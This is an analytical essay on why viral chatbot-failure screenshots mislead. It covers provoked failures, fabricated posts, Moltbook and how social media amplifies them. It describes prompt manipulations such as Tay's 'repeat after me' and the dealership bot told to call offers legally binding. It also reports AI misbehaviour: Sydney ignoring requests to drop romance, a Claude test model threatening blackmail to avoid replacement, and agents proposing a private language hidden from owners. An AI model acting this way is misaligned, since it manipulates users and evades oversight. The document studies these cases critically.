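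Confidentiality at work is probably a bigger obstacle, although the evidence is indirect. An employee who posts a botched summary of a client's contract also publishes part of the contract. Business and creative tasks are scarce among the Twitter screenshots, which could be because employees hold back or because work is boring to look at. Incidents inside companies with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, are probably under-reported for similar reasons.

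Embarrassment probably also affects which failures users share. A screenshot usually includes the user's question, and admitting to a failure often means admitting to having believed the chatbot. People could post Google's advice to put glue on pizza without admitting that they had followed it, so only Google looked foolish. Telling the story is much more embarrassing for someone who sent a client figures that a chatbot had invented.

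Many chatbot answers are also too long to share in a screenshot. The average answer in ShareChat is 1,115 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), which in English would be roughly 800 words. That is too much for one readable image, even without the question and earlier messages needed to understand the answer. A share link includes the full answer but exposes the whole conversation. In 2023, anyone with a ChatGPT link could read the conversation and continue it, as interviewers for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) mentioned to users when asking about their sharing habits. A user whose trouble built up over 40 private messages has no easy way to show it, because a single screenshot leaves out how it developed and a link reveals everything else in the conversation.

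## Failures that users set out to produce

Some users deliberately try to make chatbots fail. The chatbot really did produce the words in their screenshots, so confirming that an image is authentic explains very little about the failure. A reader also needs to know what the user typed beforehand and how many attempts it took, and a screenshot can easily leave out both.

### How a real output can mislead

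The simplest way to get a startling answer is to ask a question that assumes it. A chatbot asked why it hates its makers may well list reasons, and one playing a villain in a story will produce villainous lines. If the user crops the screenshot to the last reply, readers can't see the question or story that prompted it.

Many chatbots also let users save standing instructions, which apply to every conversation without appearing in any of them. A user can save a request for rude replies, ask about the weather and post the entire exchange, and readers will see what looks like an unprovoked insult. A share link would reveal any cropping but may not show the saved instructions.

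Users can also ask the same thing again and again and post only the worst reply. Even a complete conversation is then misleading, because the attempts that didn't produce a bad reply happened in other conversations.

Suppose each attempt has probability p of producing the failure, independently of the others. All n attempts come to nothing with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of getting the failure at least once is:

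1 − (1 − p)^n

If a chatbot fails in a particular way on 1% of attempts, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing that failure at least once, and a user who tries 300 times has a 95% chance. A patient user can therefore get a screenshot of almost anything the chatbot does one time in a hundred.

A crowd can produce a rare failure even if each person tries only a few prompts. If 10,000 people each try 20 prompts, and each prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the failure, they make 200,000 attempts and about 20 succeed. Each person had only a 0.2% chance of success, and the roughly 9,980 who failed have nothing to post. Readers see about 20 screenshots from unconnected accounts, which look like independent confirmation that the chatbot does this regularly, although it behaved properly in 99.99% of the attempts.

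Real attempts aren't independent, since people reword prompts that didn't work and copy prompts that worked for others. Both habits raise the number of successes. Companies lower it by fixing the failures that become widely known.

### The people who try

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers first approached the most active participants in online discussions, then asked each of them to suggest others. The group included professors, software developers, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

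Most of these users were trying to make models fail in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Many were also worried about what the models might do, and one wanted to show people that OpenAI's chief executive did not have his models under control. Others had professional reasons, such as a job testing models or the hope of getting one. Many mentioned social credit, and one recalled a tweet of a ChatGPT parody that about 100,000 people saw. Some set out from the start to make content to post online.

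Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, though they admit that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. They mostly avoid saying how many people had each motive, because they wanted to map the range of motives, not measure it. The study therefore can't be used to estimate what share of viral screenshots comes from pranksters and what share from worried researchers. But it does cover the right population for this question, since Inie and colleagues recruited people who published their results.

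A typical attack took the interviewees between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Most of them kept no orderly record of their prompts or the replies, though many thought they should, so even an honest poster would often be unable to say how many attempts they had made.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the language of a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company took Tay offline 16 hours later, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist and sexist. Users had discovered that Tay would repeat a phrase if told to "repeat after me". A screenshot of such a tweet shows Tay's name beside abuse that somebody else wrote, but doesn't show the request to repeat it.

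Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed the chatbot Tay's failure on a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. PCWorld reported that he did not explain how the attack worked, and that many people believed Tay also learned the phrases it repeated.

Not all of Tay's abusive tweets repeated what users had dictated. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. The user was quite possibly testing Tay, but nobody had dictated the answer. A reader can't tell from the tweets alone which abuse was dictated.

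### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft was testing a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing. Roose (2023), a New York Times columnist, described in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* a two-hour exchange in which it told him that it was called Sydney, wanted to be alive and loved him, and that he should leave his wife. He told The Ringer (2023) that he had started the conversation after seeing screenshots from people who were testing the chatbot's limits. The failure he then provoked became much more famous than theirs.

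The Times published the whole transcript, so anyone can compare what Roose asked for with what he got. He asked for the dark wishes by introducing the idea of a "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide, and telling the chatbot to speak from its own and be "as unfiltered as possible". Before the passage about wanting to be free and alive, the chatbot wrote that this was "not the real me" and "just an experiment". When it later asked to change the subject, he urged it "as a friend" to keep going. In his column, Roose admits that he pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone, but he leaves out the disclaimer and gives little idea of how hard he pressed. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compares such conversations to improvised theatre, where performers build on whatever their partners offer, and the comparison fits this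 part of the transcript well.

It fits the declaration of love less well. Roose wrote that the declaration came "out of nowhere", which is slightly too strong, because he had just told the chatbot that he trusted and liked it, and had accepted its offer to tell him a secret. But he never asked for romance, and he spent much of the rest of the conversation trying to get off the subject. He asked to change the topic, said he was happily married, and suggested talking about movies and then programming languages. The chatbot returned to love every time, even after giving him sensible advice about buying a rake.

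This is the closest any of these cases comes to a chatbot acting against its user, since it ignored a clear request and told a married man that he didn't love his spouse. But a malfunction could explain much of it. By then the replies had become repetitive, and most of them ended with the same three questions. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into an unintended tone. The company thought that very long sessions confused the model.

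In the post, Microsoft also assured users that this took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won't run into it". That was probably true, since Microsoft reported in a follow-up post that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It also limited sessions to five questions and replies. Roose sent about 60 messages and first mentioned a shadow self in the 15th, so the limit would have stopped him before then. Still, 1% is 10,000 conversations in every million, and some people who talk to a chatbot for two hours are not testing it.

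### A car for a dollar and a rude poem

Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, had a chatbot on its website that ran on ChatGPT. In 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer who was looking at cars there, asked it to write a computer program. The chatbot wrote one, White posted the screenshots, and other people came to see what else it would do.

One user, Chris Bakke, got a car dealership's chatbot to accept $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. He had first told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The chatbot was therefore repeating his own wording. Colombia One's *Dealership AI Chatbot Sells Car for $1* (2024) reports that his post drew more than 20 million views. That headline omits his instructions and describes a chat message as a sale. Business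 Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) notes that the agreement wasn't legally binding.

The viral posts also left out the attempts that failed. Aharon Horwitz, chief executive of Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, told Business Insider that these far outnumbered the successes and that people had been "at it for hours". He said ordinary shoppers asked about things like brake lights and service appointments. Horwitz had an interest in defending his product, but Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused silly requests. Neither gave a count, so the success rate is unknown.

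Later tests by outsiders can't supply the missing evidence. The Autopian tried the chatbots about a day after the first reports and found that they refused irrelevant questions. Its article, stored in the AI Incident Database, says it couldn't prove that the earlier screenshots were real. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes an attempt that failed. Fullpath had shut down the Watsonville chatbot by the time the story was in the news.

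The parcel company DPD had a similar embarrassment in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, posted that its chatbot had written a poem about how terrible the company was, and added, "It also swore at me." He acknowledged in the post that he had asked for the poem. Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* reports that he had also asked for the swearing, though his sentence about it doesn't say so. According to TechInformed, DPD confirmed that the exchange came from its chatbot and blamed an error after a system update.

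Beauchamp had a real complaint, though. According to his account in Barrhead News, he was looking for a missing parcel, and the chatbot couldn't tell him anything about it, pass him to a human or give him the call centre's number. He started experimenting only after that. Fortune (2024) opened its story with the chatbot calling DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". The earlier failure probably affected more customers than the swearing did, but a post about that failure alone seems unlikely to have received 25,000 likes.

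### Trick questions

A viral trick question can make a chatbot fail without persuasion or repeated attempts, because people have already selected the question for the failure it produces. If people try 100,000 puzzles on a chatbot that solves 99.9% of them, they will find 100 that it gets wrong, and the funniest may become famous. Anyone can then reproduce that failure, perhaps every time, which makes it seem more typical than it is.

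The best-known example is the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (December 2024) reported that most models answered two, when the correct answer is three. It attributed the error to how models receive text, as numbers that stand for tokens rather than for individual letters. OpenAI's o1-preview, which worked through problems before answering, got it right but took around 22 seconds.

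By late 2025, the leading models had learned how many r's are in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows them still failing on slight variations of the question, such as one that misspells the word with an extra r, and presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. If so, a correct answer to it no longer shows that a model can count letters. The paper's examples come from a few attempts to trip up the models, so they don't show how often the models succeed.

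Researchers have tested the "car wash" question of 2026 more systematically. A user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under six conditions, 20 times each. In one condition, the prompt told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering (the STAR method). *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated that condition with Sonnet 4.6, and also tested the same instructions inside the kind of long prompt that a commercial product might use. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured which answer seven models favoured across six phrasings.

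| Test | Model | Condition | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo, February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Question alone | 0% of 20 |
| Jo, February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With STAR | 85% of 20 |
| *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | STAR only | 100% of 100 |
| *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | STAR inside two long prompts | 0% and 30% of 20 |
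| *The Model Says Walk*, March 2026 | Six of the seven models | Six phrasings | None |
| *The Model Says Walk*, March 2026 | GPT-OSS-120B | Six phrasings | All six |

So the same model can score anything from 0% to 100% on one question, depending on text that a screenshot may not show. Because the prompts differed, these results also can't establish a trend across versions of Claude. Newer models may do better, although *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) still uses wrong answers by Gemini and DeepSeek as its examples, including one that says the question is trickier than it sounds and then recommends walking.

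Even a correct answer can be misleading here. *The Model Says Walk* varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking a short way makes sense. In every model, including GPT-OSS-120B, the preference for walking changed with distance in much the same way for both destinations. The need to bring the car only shifted the preference towards driving, when it should have ruled out walking. Across this scenario and two others, the other six models got only 9 of 108 prompts right. This is good evidence that the weakness extends beyond one joke, but it doesn't show how often the models fail at ordinary questions, because the researchers chose scenarios with a hidden constraint.

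### "The user asked for it"

Companies and their defenders often dismiss provoked failures because the user asked for them. This is mostly right as a claim about how chatbots treat ordinary users. Tay repeated what people told it to, the dealership's chatbot agreed because Bakke had told it to agree, and DPD's chatbot swore on request. All three were too obedient, which is nearly the opposite of acting against the user, and they embarrassed the companies that owned them.

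Provocation by the user is a much weaker reason to dismiss a failure when someone else can get hurt. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed described a website that generated illustrated children's stories. It produced pictures of beheadings after someone fed it hostile instructions, and a child visiting such a site would not have asked for them. People who had never spoken to Tay could also see its tweets. The Decoder reported that a user called Colin Fraser negotiated a discount from the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot by posing as a manager. That was harmless because the chatbot had no power to sell cars, but the same weakness would be serious in one that could open customers' accounts.

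The harm also depends on the kind of output. Inie and colleagues observe that someone who spends twenty turns trying to get a model to produce abuse is unlikely to be shocked by the result. But if the model reveals another person's sensitive information, that person can be harmed however many turns it took.

Vulnerable users may also get the same output without trying to. One interviewee was testing a counselling model by describing his problems, "nothing crazy", when it suggested that he kill himself. A person in distress could have typed much the same messages. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that conversations like his brought out things that would be "impossible to discover in the lab", which is a fair argument for taking deliberate testers seriously.

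It therefore helps to ask how closely the prompts resemble what a person would type in earnest. No customer would sincerely tell a car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything and call its answers legally binding, but a lonely person might well spend an evening telling a chatbot that they like and trust it, and then ask it to change the subject.

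## Fabricated and mislabelled screenshots

Unlike a provoked failure, a fabricated screenshot shows words that the chatbot never produced. A mislabelled screenshot shows real text with the wrong description, for instance when people take a human's post for a machine's, or a laboratory test for something that happened to a customer.

### How people fake a screenshot

The easiest way to fake a screenshot is to change the page before capturing it. Desktop web browsers include developer tools that let anyone rewrite a page's text on their own screen. The new words appear in the right font and place, and they disappear when the user reloads the page. Because the image itself has not been edited, a search for signs of image editing will find none.

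People can also alter a screenshot after taking it. A MakeUseOf article from when Bing's chatbot was new estimated that this took five minutes and basic Photoshop skills, and showed a real and a fake ChatGPT conversation side by side. The article recommended looking for mismatched fonts and misplaced buttons, but these checks will catch only careless work. A third method is to use an image generator that can draw readable text.

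A screenshot's file may record when and on what device it was made, but it can't show that the chatbot company's servers hold a matching conversation. As people repost the image, often as a screenshot of a screenshot, they lose track of who posted it first. That person is usually the only member of the public who could supply the rest of the conversation.

### The message about a ban

In January 2026, a viral post on X claimed that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had banned a user. In a message attributed to Claude, the user was told they had been "banned and reported to authorities". According to *Anthropic*, a report by the computer security news site BleepingComputer, the message wasn't real and the company denied banning legitimate accounts.

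Outsiders could do little to check this. They can test a strange answer by asking the chatbot the same question, but testing a ban notice would mean risking a ban. The case against the screenshot therefore rests largely on Anthropic's word, though the company should know what notices its products display.

Its denial about legitimate accounts can't be true in general. Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, receiving 52,000 appeals and reversing 1,700 bans, and presumably some of those reversals involved people who had done nothing wrong. One mistaken suspension also went viral. Pato Molina, chief technology officer of the Argentine financial firm Belo, complained that Anthropic had shut down more than 60 of the firm's accounts for no apparent reason. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports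 that Anthropic cited policy violations without specifying which terms Belo had broken, and later treated the suspension as a false positive. Belo got its access back after 15 hours, though Tom's Hardware points out that nobody can tell whether the bad publicity helped.

A person scrolling past the two posts would have had trouble telling which to believe. Molina's was much easier to check, because he named himself and his employer, and dozens of colleagues could have contradicted him.

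### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, is a forum modelled on Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post while people watch. Its agents run on OpenClaw, a program that lets people operate an AI assistant from their own computers. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness and founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes an exchange in which one agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us" and others proposed a private language for agents. Reason (2026) quoted a New York Post headline that read "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall." If agents really were arranging to talk where their owners couldn't follow, they would have come close to acting against the user.

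Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. In a post quoted in 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn't being used to plot an AI*, he reported that two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and that the third showed a post that didn't exist. Stewart had no obvious wish to play the matter down. His institute has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and he told The Verge, for *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, that scheming by AI systems was "a real thing that we should care about".

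His findings are good reason to distrust all three screenshots, but they don't prove that a person wrote the two posts he traced. An agent might promote its owner's product without anyone dictating the words. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* describes an agent called Eudaemon_0 that campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents and favoured an app its own user had created. The article suggests that this was "excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some direct human control. Somebody could have deleted the third post, and Reason says only that it may never have existed.

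People had several ways to influence or dictate what an agent posted. Owners write the files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the agents to programmable personas, though it notes that some owners leave their agents much more latitude than others. Owners can also tell an agent exactly what to post, as an X user quoted by The Daily Dot pointed out. The same user was sure that people were behind most of the top posts, but The Daily Dot called that claim unverifiable.

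People could also post on Moltbook without an agent. Fortune (2026) reported that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind the site's 1.5 million supposed agents, and no check to distinguish AI from ordinary scripts. 404 Media found that an exposed database let people post as any agent. One person obtained a verified account in the name of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and later admitted using a trick to get it.

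Stewart described a middle category of posts in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026), those that an AI wrote after a human had steered it towards the topic. Much of Moltbook may belong in this category. Nobody can usefully say whether such a post is "real" without knowing what the human typed.

A claim to have faked a viral post also needs checking. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared a post about bots planning a platform that humans couldn't read. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, then claimed that he had written it in 20 minutes, according to Complex, which treated this as an allegation. That caution was wise, because Schenk (2026), in *Fact Check*, found that Girnus regularly posts satirical stories in the first person, including one in which he is a vice president at OpenAI. Schenk was investigating another of these stories, in which Girnus claimed to own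 eleven properties in the metaverse. A screenshot of its opening had spread without the rest of the text, which would have shown that it was a joke. None of this shows that Girnus lied about the Moltbook post, but his claim alone doesn't establish who wrote it.

The debunking's claims also became much stronger as people repeated them. Complex quotes MIT Technology Review as finding a lot more human involvement than there seemed to be, while Business Today (2026) presented the magazine's investigation as finding that the viral posts were human-made.

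### What the timing of the posts shows

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human influence from autonomous posting on a large scale, using 226,938 posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, usually every four hours or more, look at the forum and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals and that a person's prompts would disturb the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

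CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li counted agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Li then found the first agent to use the keywords for each of six viral themes, such as consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans. None of these first agents was in the autonomous group, and Li concluded that people had overwhelmingly driven the viral narratives.

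That conclusion may be correct, but the timing is weak evidence for it. An agent that wakes on a perfect schedule can still choose not to post. If it posts with probability q each time it wakes, independently of what it did before, the gaps follow a geometric distribution and:

CoV = √(1 − q)

An agent that posts on half of its wakings therefore scores about 0.71, so it isn't classed as autonomous even though no human is involved. To score below 0.5, it has to post on more than three-quarters of its wakings. This simple model can't produce a long-run CoV above 1, so the most irregular agents need another explanation. It could be human prompting, but it could also be an owner who turns the computer off for a weekend.

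The result about the six themes is also less striking than it sounds. Li could classify the first poster by timing for only four of the six. Since 84.7% of classifiable agents fall outside the autonomous group, four agents picked at random would all fall outside it about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The first agent to use a keyword also may not have written the post that later went viral.

Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on and relied mainly on a shutdown after the security breach, when the site reset every agent's login. The paper contradicts itself about which agents returned first. In one passage it was the human-influenced agents, and in another the scheduled agents resumed before their human operators did. Li also describes the shutdown as lasting 44 hours, but the start and end times given are nearly 68 hours apart. Stewart checked only three screenshots, but his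 evidence about the posts that frightened people is better because he traced the posts themselves.

Nobody has fully explained Crustafarianism, a religion founded by an AI agent. The agent's owner said it happened "while I slept". Li points to the agent's irregular timing and to the absurd humour of its first post, which he or she takes as a sign of human writing, although language models can be absurd too. Astral Codex Ten suspects that a human helped to keep the religion going, but notes that AI systems often produce vague religions when left to themselves. The agent's instructions and a complete record of what its owner typed would probably show how much a human contributed.

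### Test results retold as events

A description can be wrong even when nobody has forged anything. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails indicating that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. The testers had invented the engineer and built the scenario to leave the model few other options.

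The test shows what the model could do in that situation, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that Claude blackmailed any user. A post saying "Claude blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced" would be accurate in almost every word, yet most readers would picture a real engineer. Adding "in a test with an invented company" would prevent the mistake, but those are the words that someone writing a short, exciting post is most likely to cut.

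When the Moltbook agents seemed to want a secret language, Fortune (2026) recalled a similar case from 2017. In a laboratory experiment with no customers involved, Facebook researchers had trained programs to negotiate with one another, and the programs drifted from English into a repetitive shorthand. Some press accounts turned this into a story about engineers shutting down an AI that had invented its own language. In fact, the researchers changed the training to keep the programs to English because they wanted them to be able to negotiate with people.

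### Ways to check a screenshot

The available checks answer different questions, and even a successful one can leave the cause of a failure unclear.

| Check | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share link on the company's own site | Whether the service stored the conversation | Saved instructions, and attempts in other conversations |
| Running the prompt again | Whether the chatbot can fail this way, if it does so again | Nearly everything, if it doesn't |
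| The poster's full transcript | What the user typed, if the transcript is honest | Whether the poster edited it |
| The company's server logs | Whether the chatbot produced the words, and after what prompt | How outsiders can verify the company's account of them |
| An independent fact-checker | Where a story began and whether its source is a satirist | What happened in a private conversation |

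A share link is usually the best of these checks for an ordinary reader, if the web address belongs to the company. The poster can't edit the chatbot's replies on the company's page, as they could in their own browser before taking a screenshot. But the page may omit custom instructions and the memory that some chatbots keep of a user's earlier conversations. The lack of a link proves little, since an honest user may not want to publish the rest of the conversation.

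On Moltbook, a link to a post showed that the post existed and which account it came from, but not whether the agent or its owner had written the text. The site's own logs wouldn't have shown that either.

Running the prompt again is the check that people recommend most often, and they tend to misread the result when nothing happens. Suppose a reader thinks a screenshot is equally likely to be real or fake, and that if it is fake the chatbot never gives that answer. The reader tries the prompt n times without success. If the screenshot is real and the chatbot gives the answer with probability p on each attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability that the screenshot is real becomes:

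(1 − p)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − p)ⁿ)

Ten failed attempts to reproduce a screenshot reduce the probability that it is genuine from 50% to 0.1% if the chatbot gives that answer half the time, but only to 47% if it gives the answer 1% of the time. The reader usually doesn't know how often the chatbot gives the answer.

Failure to reproduce a screenshot is even weaker evidence of fabrication if the company may have fixed the problem without announcing it. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that, if the failure was real, the company fixed it before the reader tried. After ten unsuccessful attempts, there is still a 33% probability that the screenshot is genuine, even if the chatbot used to give that answer half the time. A missing custom instruction has much the same effect, because the reader is then testing a different prompt from the one that produced the screenshot.

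The 50% starting point is arbitrary, because none of these investigators estimated what share of viral failures is fake. Google's Liz Reid mentioned a very large number of faked AI Overviews without counting them. Stewart's sample was three screenshots on one subject, chosen because they were famous, so the one nonexistent post among them can't be used to estimate how many chatbot screenshots are fake.

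### How much a company's denial is worth

The company holds the best evidence about a screenshot and also has the most to gain from calling it fake. Its denial is informative only if it is less likely to deny a real failure than a fake one. Suppose that, among the screenshots it comments on, a company denies 95% of the fakes and 20% of the real failures. If a screenshot had a 50% chance of being fake, a denial would raise that to 83%. If the company denied everything, the probability would stay at 50%.

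Companies sometimes admit their chatbots' failures. DPD confirmed that its chatbot had sworn at a customer, and Google accepted that the glue and rock answers were real while denying the one about the Golden Gate Bridge. Such admissions are against a company's interest, which makes its denials more believable, but the denials still aren't conclusive because a company may admit only what others have already confirmed.

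A precise denial also deserves more trust than a vague one. Google took a risk when it claimed that certain overviews "never appeared", since one reliable witness could have disproved it. Its earlier remark that the bad answers came from uncommon queries was much safer, because only Google could count the queries.

A company can sincerely deny that a screenshot is real and still be wrong, because its staff may search for the exact words and miss a conversation that the user has deleted, or one that took place in another firm's product running on the same model. A denial is therefore more useful when the company explains what it searched and lets someone else check. Business Insider's reading of some of the car dealership chatbot's logs was a partial example.

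## What social media and newsrooms amplify

A post showing a chatbot failure usually reaches a mass audience in three steps: other users reshare it, the platform's software ranks it above other posts, and journalists write about it.

Nobody seems to have measured these steps for chatbot failures. Individual posts have view counts, such as the 20 million for the post about the $1 Chevrolet, but apparently no study compares the reach of posts about failures with that of posts about successes, or the reach of a false screenshot with that of its correction. The existing research is about politics and news, mostly in the United States, so applying it to chatbots is an inference.

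### What people reshare

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted moral-emotional words, such as "hate", which appear in both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. After adjusting for other influences, such as the tweeter's follower count, each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets for gun control, 17% more for same-sex marriage and 24% more for climate change. Words that were moral but not emotional made almost no difference.

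Whether positive or negative words spread further depended on the topic. In the mostly celebratory tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. In tweets about climate change, negative words were associated with more retweets, while positive ones had no clear effect. People seem to have reshared whatever suited the prevailing mood on a topic, and for chatbot failures that mood is often mockery.

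Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original data but did not find them consistently in six other collections of tweets, on subjects such as COVID-19, #MeToo and Brexit. Before adjusting for other influences, they found that moral-emotional words went with more sharing in only two of the six. They had enough information to make the original adjustments for those two. After adjustment, each moral-emotional word went with 27% more sharing in one collection and only 1% more in the other.

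They then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that the letters X, Y and Z make tweets spread. A higher count of these letters went with more sharing in four of the six collections. In five, it predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words did. Their point was that huge collections of tweets can contain statistically significant correlations that mean nothing. (One of the six was a poor test of either theory, because it contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets and so couldn't show what separates a viral tweet from an ignored one.)

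*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports a new study of 849,266 messages, with methods registered in advance. Each moral-emotional word was associated with about 15% more sharing. The paper also combines 27 studies from five laboratories, with an average increase of 12%. The published version puts that average at 13%, according to *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. Two of the four authors had worked on the 2017 paper, but registering the methods left them less room to pick a favourable analysis.

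The average correlation between strong language and retweets now looks real, though smaller than first estimated. It doesn't show that the words cause the sharing, since a shocking event attracts both. The selection bias is much the same whether people are reacting to the wording or to the event, because feeds will over-represent shocking events if posts about them spread further.

The effect is also modest. At 13% per word, a post with five moral-emotional words would get 84% more retweets than one with none. The invented example of dull errors and hostile outbursts assumed a 5-million-fold difference in the chance of publicity, far larger than any effect found in this research. But these studies compared tweets on the same topic, and a chatbot's wrong date differs from its declaration of love in much more than wording. Nobody has measured how much more widely the declaration would spread.

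Outrage may also help false posts spread. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) studied more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets. It classed a link as misinformation if professional raters considered its source unreliable, so some of the articles may have been accurate. In four sets of tweets, the odds that a response contained outrage were between 1.35 and 2.66 times as high for unreliable sources as for reliable ones. Tweets that drew outrage also had several times as many shares, whether or not the source was reliable. Some of that outrage may be a result of the sharing, because a tweet that more people see will collect more angry replies.

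McLoughlin and colleagues also ran two experiments that avoid this problem. In the first, 730 Americans read 20 headlines that fact-checkers had rated true or false. They were more willing to share the headlines chosen to provoke outrage, and whether a headline was true made no significant difference. In the second, with 745 participants, outrage had no significant effect on how well people told true headlines from false ones. So people who share an outrageous falsehood may not have been fooled by it. McLoughlin and colleagues speculate that people caught doing this can say they only meant that the story was "outrageous if true".

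If people treat chatbot screenshots the same way, resharing will do little to filter out the fabricated ones. Fakers even have an advantage, because they can make the chatbot's words as outrageous as they like. The Facebook data also suggest that few people will check. Links that drew more angry reactions had more shares from users who hadn't opened them, although other emotional reactions showed a similar pattern.

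### What ranking adds

A tweet's retweet count depends on how many people the platform shows it to, as well as on how many choose to share it. Social media platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to react to them. In April 2023, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

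In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of ranking from the effect of whom people follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected the first ten tweets the software had selected for each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

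The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much ratings varied among the chronological tweets.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

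The software also selected tweets that were more hostile to the reader's political opponents than those in the chronological feed, by 0.24 SD. Readers said they slightly preferred the software's choices overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than the chronological ones, so their deliberate preferences can't fully explain the anger.

Most chatbot failures aren't political, so the figures for all tweets are probably the better guide. A failure with a partisan angle, such as Google's overview calling Barack Obama a Muslim, may be amplified more. Disputed screenshots may also be amplified, because replies calling an image fake and the two minutes a reader spends working out whether a conversation is real both count as engagement.

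Milli and colleagues also ranked about 20 tweets for each person by what that person had said they wanted to see. The resulting feeds were less angry. They were also less partisan, mainly because they dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. If the same happened with posts about AI, enthusiasts would see fewer failures and critics would see fewer successes. Both groups might enjoy their feeds more without getting a more accurate picture of chatbots.

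The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The study covers about two weeks on a platform that has since become X, but it is still much better evidence about ranking than retweet counts. William Brady, who worked on the 2017 study and the outrage study, told Northwestern University (2024) that algorithms and human psychology are both to blame, because the algorithms amplify biases that people already have.

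### What the press picks up

Newsrooms have a commercial reason to care about what readers click on. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used experiments from Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait. Between January 2013 and April 2015, Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story, so these experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of tweets. The researchers kept the 12,448 of 22,743 experiments that suited their analysis, covering 53,699 headlines with more than 205 million views in total.

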